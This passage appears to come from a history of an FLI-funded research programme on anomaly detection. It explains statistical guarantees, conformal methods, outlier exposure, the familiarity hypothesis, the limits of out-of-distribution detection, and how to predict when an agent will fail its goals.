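Kumar reports that after the 2018 paper, Dietterich told FLI that he and his colleagues could "guarantee, with high probability," that the method finds 99% of new objects. The theorem allows a target of 99%, but the experiments went no higher than 98%. If the user divides the permitted 1% evenly between *q* and ε, each sample needs about 32 million points when 10% of inputs are aliens and about 3.5 billion when 1% are. A car maker might collect that many images, but an insect survey couldn't.

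The theorem also assumes that future aliens come from the same distribution as those in the unlabelled sample, so the mix of kinds must stay the same even if the overall fraction of aliens changes. Suppose 80% of the aliens in a stream survey are twigs, of which the system misses 1%, and 20% are insects that closely resemble a known group, of which it misses 21%. The overall miss rate is 5%. At another stream, where the two kinds are equally common, the same threshold misses 11%. The theorem gives no guarantee for kinds of object that never appeared in the sample, which is a serious restriction for a project about unknown unknowns.

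The nominal inputs must also match across the two samples. If the clean sample consists of laboratory photographs and the mixture consists of field photographs, familiar insects may score higher in the field photographs for reasons unrelated to their class, and the formula will attribute some of that difference to aliens.

Liu and colleagues also wrote that a guarantee of this type makes no sense against an adversary, because an adversary can choose inputs that score low, so there is no fixed distribution of aliens. They acknowledged that where a single missed alien is dangerous, there is little to do except collect more data or accept more false alarms. The theorem puts no limit on false alarms. The journal version adds a way to estimate the false alarm rate from the clean sample once the threshold is set, but users can't set a low rate in advance.

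The hardest requirement to meet is the upper bound on α. It cannot be determined from the two samples without further assumptions, because some of the inputs in the mixture that look nominal could be aliens. Any α above the true value fits the data equally well, up to α = 1, where the whole mixture is alien. Liu and colleagues cite a 2010 proof that, under mild conditions, no method can produce a useful upper bound for every distribution.

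The bound on α therefore has to come from outside knowledge or from inspecting some of the inputs. Suppose a specialist checks 1,000 random inputs and finds 100 aliens. The specialist can then be 95% confident that α is below 12%, but with 100 labelled aliens no longer needs the formula. A threshold just below the second-lowest of the aliens' 100 scores would catch at least 95% of aliens from the same source, with about 96% confidence. Liu and colleagues' method is most useful when there is good outside knowledge of α and labelling is impractical.

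### Dividing the data and estimating the alien fraction

The 2022 journal version, which does not list FLI among its funders, addressed two of the practical problems. The first was how to divide a fixed amount of data between the clean sample and the mixture. The group's formula for the best split makes the mixture about (1 − α)^(−2/3) times as large as the clean sample, if the user divides the permitted failure probability equally between the two. With 10% aliens (α = 0.1), the mixture gets 52% of the data, and with 90% it gets 82%. When aliens are rare, which is when the most data is needed, an even split is already close to the best one, so the formula reduces the data needed very little.

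The second problem was what to do without an upper bound on α. The group compared nine estimators, eight of them adapted from earlier work. All nine estimate the smallest α compatible with the data, which attributes as much of the mixture as possible to the known classes. The true α may be higher, so even a perfect estimate of this minimum isn't guaranteed to be the upper bound that the theorem needs. The minimum equals the true α only when aliens are sufficiently distinct from nominal inputs.

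Four of the estimators compare the samples using kernel functions, which measure similarity between points. Four others train a classifier to tell clean inputs from the mixture and estimate α from how well it does. One of these, called SPY, hides some clean points in the mixture and uses the classifier's scores for them to decide which other points are probably aliens. The group's own estimator tries increasing values of α, simulating mixtures for each, and stops at the first value where the observed irregularities in the alien score curve are no larger than chance would produce.

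On simulated data with few aliens and small samples, the two kernel estimators that worked on the raw features badly overestimated α. Converting the data to anomaly scores before estimating helped somewhat. Every method except SPY approached the true value as the samples grew. Two of the classifier methods, C-ROC and ROC, tended to underestimate α, while the kernel methods and the group's own tended to overestimate it.

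The researchers then tested five of the nine on the UCI datasets, leaving out the kernel methods because they took too much computation. SPY consistently overestimated α and caused many false alarms. The other four performed similarly, and on the larger datasets they did nearly as well as using the true α. The group's own estimator was among the best, but it seriously underestimated α on the forest cover data when it used Isolation Forest scores.

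Liu and colleagues recommend computing three estimates of α: their own, C-ROC's and that of another classifier method called C-PS. If the three agree, the user takes the group's own estimate; otherwise, the user takes C-ROC's. This routine is sensible, but it loses the guarantee. It also relies on C-ROC when the estimates disagree, and C-ROC tends to underestimate α, which leads to more missed aliens.

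### Later results on rare anomalies

Later work by others suggests that this algorithm is not the only one that needs far more data when aliens are rare. In *Rare anomalies require large datasets*, Klüttermann and Müller (2025) studied an easier problem, which was how many points it takes to show that an unlabelled sample contains any anomalies at all, given a clean sample for comparison. They ran more than three million statistical tests on simulated data with five detectors. Detecting the presence of anomalies half the time took about *c*/ν² points, where ν is the share of anomalies and *c* ranged from about 2 for the best detector to 30 for the worst. With 1% anomalies, that is between 20,000 and 300,000 points.

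This is a curve fitted to simulations. Klüttermann and Müller call it a lower bound, but they did not prove that no method can do better. It depends on the square of the anomaly rate in the same way as the 2018 theorem. The theorem's numbers are far larger because they are for a harder task, locating the lowest-scoring few percent of the aliens with 95% confidence.

Other researchers have used conformal methods to control false alarms instead of missed aliens. According to *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026), Bates, Candès and colleagues showed in 2023 how to do this with any anomaly score. Each new input gets a p-value based on its rank among held-out nominal inputs. For example, if there are 99 held-out inputs and the new one looks more anomalous than all of them, its p-value is 1/100. A standard procedure then flags the inputs whose p-values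 are small enough, so that on average no more than, say, 10% of the alarms are false.

This guarantee holds without an estimate of α and for outliers from any distribution, including one nobody has seen before. But it does not limit how many aliens the system misses, so a poor detector can satisfy it by flagging almost nothing.

The size of the held-out sample also matters far more when aliens are rare, as *Calibrated Order-Randomized Rosenblatt Tests* (2026) points out. Suppose a system tests 1,000 inputs and allows 10% of the inputs it flags to be false alarms. To flag a single alien, the procedure needs a p-value of 0.0001 or less, which is possible only with at least 9,999 held-out nominal inputs. If there are ten aliens and all stand out clearly, 999 held-out inputs are enough.

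Research on these methods continued through 2026. *Everywhere Valid Bounds* bounds the share of false alarms at all thresholds at once, so an analyst can look at the results before choosing a threshold. *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization* (2026) extends the p-values to conditional novelties, which are unusual only in their context. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) presents a software package for the technique.

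In the Oregon State group's first-year tests, conformal prediction failed on inputs whose class was missing from the training data. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025) returned to this problem in *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification*. They proved that the share of new inputs whose usual label set contains the true label cannot exceed the share that belong to a known class. Their method adds a "joker" label, which stands for every class not yet seen, and includes it in the set unless there is enough evidence that the input's class is known.

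That evidence comes partly from classes that occur only once in the data. If a survey of 999 specimens contains 29 species that appear only once, the p-value for "the next specimen is a new species" is (29 + 1)/1,000, or 3%. The method can refine this p-value by counting only those of the 29 specimens that resemble the common species at least as closely as the new specimen does. If there are four, the p-value falls to (4 + 1)/1,000, or 0.5%, and the method can drop the joker with more confidence.

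Xie and colleagues restore the coverage guarantee, but they assume that known and new classes come from the same source in random order. That assumption suits a survey that has not yet found every species in a stream, but not the insect classifier, whose classes people chose in advance. If every class in such a collection has several images, none occurs only once, and with 999 images the p-value is 0.1% for any new image. The method would then normally drop the joker, its label for an unseen class, even if the image showed a twig.

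## 2017–2026: Detecting unfamiliar inputs in deep networks

The Oregon State group's benchmark compared detectors on measured features, such as a wine's acidity, whereas a deep network learns its own features from raw pixels or words. The simplest way to detect an unfamiliar input is to raise an alarm when the network's highest class probability is low. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) tested this rule on images, text and speech in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. The rule became the usual baseline for later methods after the paper was published in 2017.

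The rule can work even when a network is very confident about inputs that fit none of its classes. A classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%, but it was usually even more confident about real digits, so confidence separated the two with an AUC of 0.90. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, the AUC for separating CIFAR-100 images from photographs of scenes was 0.91.

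Unfamiliar inputs were harder to detect when they resembled the training data. For a program trained on Wall Street Journal articles to label parts of speech, the rule detected words from tweets with an AUC of 0.80. The AUC was only 0.61 for words from blogs, which are closer in style to newspaper articles.

In the image tests, the unfamiliar photographs came from a different collection than the familiar ones. Garrepalli, a student in Dietterich's group, noted in *Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection* (2022) that differences in how people collect and process images may make this task easier than detecting a new class. Garrepalli held out 20 of CIFAR-100's classes and trained a network on the other 80. The same rule then had an AUC of 0.675. The two studies used different networks, but the gap between their results is large.

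### Outlier exposure

If a classifier is too confident about twigs, one remedy is to show it many things that are not insects and train it to be unsure about them. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, did this with large public collections of images and text. For a classifier with *k* classes, the training minimises

average of −log *f_y*(*x*) over known examples + λ × average of −(1/*k*) Σ log *f_c*(*x*′) over outside examples,

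where *f_c* is the probability the network gives to class *c*, *y* is the correct class, and the sum runs over all *k* classes. The first part is ordinary training. The second is smallest when the network gives every class the same probability. If a three-class insect classifier gives a twig 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%, the second part is 2.40. At one third each it falls to 1.10, the lowest possible value. The weight λ was 0.5 for images and 1 for text.

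The researchers took trained classifiers and briefly trained them further with the outside examples. For small images, the examples came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection scraped from the web. For larger images, they came from about 22,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For text, they were sentences from Wikipedia. The researchers then tested the classifiers on other kinds of anomaly, without adjusting the method to them. The table gives the averages for images, with the alarm threshold set to catch 95% of the anomalies.

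| Known images | False alarms before | False alarms after | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 6.3% | 0.1% | 0.980 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.9% | 9.5% | 0.893 | 0.978 |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.7% | 38.5% | 0.731 | 0.879 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 66.3% | 14.0% | 0.649 | 0.922 |
| Scenes (Places365) | 63.5% | 28.2% | 0.665 | 0.906 |

On text, with 90% of anomalies caught, the false-alarm rate fell from 42.4% to 4.9% for newsgroup posts and from 74.9% to 27.3% for film reviews. The improvements are large but not always enough for practical use. The tests had one anomaly for every five normal inputs, and at that ratio the improved CIFAR-100 classifier still raises about two false alarms for each correct one.

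The outside examples must be varied but need not resemble the anomalies. A classifier of house numbers learned to flag emojis after training with photographs of natural scenes as outside examples. Adding noise to familiar images did not help, because the network memorised the noise. Using CIFAR-10's ten classes as outside examples hardly helped a CIFAR-100 classifier, but 50,000 varied web images worked almost as well as a much larger sample.

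Outlier exposure also partly fixed a failure in density estimators, which are supposed to give unfamiliar images a low probability. One such network, trained on CIFAR-10, gave images of house numbers a higher probability than the photographs it had learned from. Its AUC was 0.158, far worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Outlier exposure raised it to 0.758.

The paper credits "a grant from the Future of Life Institute" without specifying which one. It was presumably the 2015 award, since Dietterich was one of the paper's three authors. In November 2022, Dietterich still listed FLI on his university web page among the funders of his group's work on anomaly detection.

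Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, found that outlier exposure lowered a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy by over 10% on images that had changed in appearance but still belonged to known classes. A network trained this way may also give low confidence to a familiar stonefly photographed under new lighting. Hendrycks and colleagues had chosen λ to keep the loss of accuracy negligible, but they measured that loss on ordinary test images. Outlier exposure also did not do well in later large-scale tests. Liu and colleagues, comparing such methods with their own guaranteed thresholds, pointed out that it offers no direct control over the share of aliens detected.

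### Missing familiar features

Classical anomaly detectors can run on the features inside a network, but they work badly there. In Garrepalli's CIFAR-100 tests, Isolation Forest, the best all-round detector in the 2016 benchmark, had an AUC of 0.510, and Local Outlier Factor had 0.441. The network's highest raw score, or "max logit", did much better at 0.717. It also beat the highest class probability, which doesn't change when all the raw scores fall by the same amount.

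To find out whether the features or the scoring rules were to blame, Garrepalli trained "oracles", classifiers that learn from labelled examples of the supposedly unknown classes. Oracles are useless in practice, but their scores give an idea of how much information the features contain. The better of two oracles scored 0.803 on CIFAR-100, and only 0.822 when the network itself had also trained on the unknown classes. On this dataset, then, better scoring offered more room for improvement than better features. Oracle scores are not strict ceilings, since the two oracles scored 0.895 and 0.786 on the same set of CIFAR-10 features. Garrepalli credits FLI among the work's funders.

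Dietterich and Guyer argued in *The Familiarity Hypothesis* (2022) that the highest raw score works for detecting unfamiliar images mainly because those images lack familiar features, not because the network registers anything new. The raw score for class *k* is a weighted sum, Σ *w_kj z_j*, where *z_j* is the activation of feature *j* and *w_kj* is its weight for that class.

Suppose a stonefly's score of 4 consists of 2 points for its two tails, 1 for its claws and 1 for its gills. A twig has none of these and scores 0, so the system raises an alarm. A stonefly with its tails hidden under a leaf scores 2, which may cause a false alarm. If a complete stonefly lies next to an unknown beetle, the score is still 4, so the system misses the beetle.

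Dietterich and Guyer first counted how many features each image activated above a chosen level in a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes. Images of those classes activated about ten features, while images of the other four classes activated about six. They then trained a classifier on eight kinds of object, including birds and trains, and tested it on 857 images of seven other kinds. They blurred the objects in familiar images and recorded what changed, to find out which features responded to the object and not the background.

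The lowest-scoring unfamiliar image scored about 7.5 points below the usual level for a known object. Features that normally count in favour of a class when its object is present accounted for 6.2 of those points. Features whose presence counts against a class accounted for only 0.1, although the effect should have appeared there if the network had been reacting to novelty. Across all 857 images, the missing familiar features explained nearly all the variation in scores. The classifier was a weak detector, with an AUC of 0.67, so the experiment is better evidence about how the score works than about good detectors in general.

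The hypothesis also led to three predictions, which the experiments supported:

- **Using only relevant features should help.** The Mahalanobis method measures an image's distance from the average of the nearest class and doesn't select features class by class. Its AUC ranged from 0.45 to 0.63 over five tests, against 0.73 to 0.88 for the highest raw score.
- **Hiding a familiar object should make it look new.** When the researchers blurred the familiar objects, the AUC fell from 0.67 to 0.54.
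- **Training on extra classes should help.** Adding 80 classes to a network that had to recognise ten raised the AUC from 0.757 to 0.886.

The result for extra classes is the weakest evidence because varied training would probably also help under other explanations. But even after the extra training, images of new classes still activated fewer features, and the Mahalanobis method still reached only 0.588.

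Dietterich and Guyer did not test images with a new object beside a familiar one. They suggested finding each object first and scoring it separately, which would catch the beetle if the object finder noticed it. They also predicted that an attacker could easily hide a new object by raising the score of some known class. Their acknowledgements list DARPA contracts but not the FLI grant.

The hypothesis fits a result in *Open-Set Recognition* (2021) by Vaze, Han and colleagues. They found that the better a network classifies known classes, the better it detects new ones, across different network designs and training methods. They matched or beat more elaborate methods by improving an ordinary classifier and using its highest raw score to detect new classes. If a network reliably finds the features of a stonefly, their absence is stronger evidence that the image shows something else.

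This helps less when the new class shares most of those features. On ImageNet, Dietterich and Guyer reported an AUC of 0.818 for an easy set of new classes and 0.732 for a hard one. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) describes a "familiarity trap", in which a network confidently mistakes new classes for very similar known ones.

More recent work suggests that networks contain some evidence of novelty that the raw scores discard. In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) argue that small weights in the last layer suppress features that don't help separate the known classes but could help detect unknown ones. Their method uses the features both before and after the network applies these weights. It significantly outperformed earlier methods on several network designs, and both sets of features contributed. This agrees with Garrepalli's finding that an oracle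 can extract more evidence of novelty from the features than the highest raw score provides.

### What detection can and cannot achieve

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, proved that no method can guarantee better results than chance without assumptions about which unfamiliar inputs matter. For example, any useful detector accepts most familiar inputs, and if all the unfamiliar inputs look like the ones it accepts, it will miss them all. The 2018 guarantee from Oregon State avoids this problem because its unlabelled sample contains examples of the unfamiliar inputs to expect.

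Even a perfect description of the familiar data isn't enough to determine which detector is best. Li and colleagues illustrate this with familiar data that follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and unfamiliar data with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. A correct density model scores a point by its distance from 0, which gives an AUC of about 0.86. A wrong model that places the familiar data far to the left of 0 gives higher anomaly scores to larger numbers, and its AUC is about 0.92. The wrong model does better only because the unfamiliar data happen to lie to the right of the familiar data. If their mean were −2, its AUC would be 0.08.

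Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures of density estimators on image data to poor estimates of the density. Li and colleagues think the problem is more fundamental, because the density of familiar data is not the probability that an input came from somewhere else. The example supports Li and colleagues on that point, but it also shows why that probability is hard to estimate without knowing something about the alien inputs.

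Their main criticism is that a classifier trained only on known classes may not learn the features needed to detect new ones. Some detectors measure how far an input's features are from those of the training data, and others measure how uncertain the network's prediction is. Both can be low for an input from a new class. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy, and then tested it on dogs. Its training did not require it to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat, and the Mahalanobis method had an AUC of 0.537. Uncertainty can also be high for familiar images, because a photograph of several objects may have several correct labels. The AUC for telling such photographs from unfamiliar ones was only about 0.6.

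They also tested 14 networks trained on ImageNet. With the threshold set to let through 95% of the familiar images, methods based on the network's outputs missed over 60% of the unfamiliar ones on average. The outlier exposure table instead fixes detection at 95% and reports false alarms. A language network that judged whether one sentence follows from another also missed more than 90% of the examples from each of two other text collections.

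Larger networks and more training data improve detection, but slowly for classes close to the known ones. The largest model compared was DINOv2, a 2023 image model pretrained on internet-scale data. On new classes that resemble ImageNet's, even an oracle using DINOv2's features stayed below an AUC of 0.95, and the best practical method did worse. Li and colleagues overstate this result when they call the oracle's error irreducible, because their oracle could draw only a flat boundary through the features, and a more flexible boundary might do better. The result also doesn't show how well the much stronger models of 2026 would do.

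How well an added "anything else" class detects unfamiliar inputs depends on the examples used to train it. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else". It correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Li and colleagues recommend methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. Zhang and colleagues' theorem implies that such methods would still need some assumption about that distribution.

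### Models that have seen much of the web

A twig was alien to the insect classifier because it appeared in neither the training images nor the list of 54 labels. If the classifier starts from a model trained on much of the web, that model's training data almost certainly includes twigs, and the model may represent them well. But twigs are still not among the 54 labels, so the insect survey still needs a way to flag them.

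This makes test results harder to interpret. Researchers usually hold out some classes from the labelled data and treat them as unseen, but the earlier web training probably included pictures of them. A good score may then mean that the model recognises the held-out objects, and doesn't tell us how it would react to something truly new. The problem existed on a smaller scale in 2018. Hendrycks and colleagues removed the CIFAR images from their web collection, but that would not remove every other picture of the same kinds of object.

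Models that connect images with language can compare a picture with written descriptions, so a user can add "twig", "leaf" and "worm" to the list of labels without collecting new training images. This turns those objects into known unknowns. The approach is practical for an insect survey, where specialists can list most of what ends up in a net, but it doesn't cover an object that nobody thought to list. Language models are also hard to test on unfamiliar inputs, because their training text covers most topics a tester might choose.

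Things that did not exist or were unknown when training ended make a cleaner test. Dietterich and Guyer mention newly discovered species and new vehicles such as hoverboards and electric unicycles. Few such examples exist at any time, and they stop being new once pictures of them enter the next model's training data.

### Predicting when an agent will miss its target

The 2015 plan also covered agents, and Dietterich's group later worked on predicting when an agent with a fixed policy, or set of decision rules, will fail to achieve its user's goals. *Will My Robot Achieve My Goals?* (Guyer and Dietterich, 2022) describes an "autonomy contract" under which the agent acts alone but must alert the user when its chance of success drops below an agreed level. The user gives a target range for the total reward, and at each step a random forest estimates the probability of ending within it. Conformal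 prediction then corrects the estimates using past runs. Guyer and Dietterich tested the method on small battles in the video game StarCraft 2 and on a simulated river where an agent removes invasive tamarisk trees. They used 10,000 runs of each, a quarter for training, a quarter for calibration and half for testing. The predicted probabilities differed from the observed success rates by an average of 1.3 percentage points in StarCraft 2 and 0.4 in the river simulation. The experiments did not test whether alerts came early enough for a user to help. The guarantee from conformal prediction holds on average over runs, and only if new runs resemble the old ones, so it doesn't cover an agent that meets an unknown unknown. DARPA funded the work, and the acknowledgements do not mention FLI.
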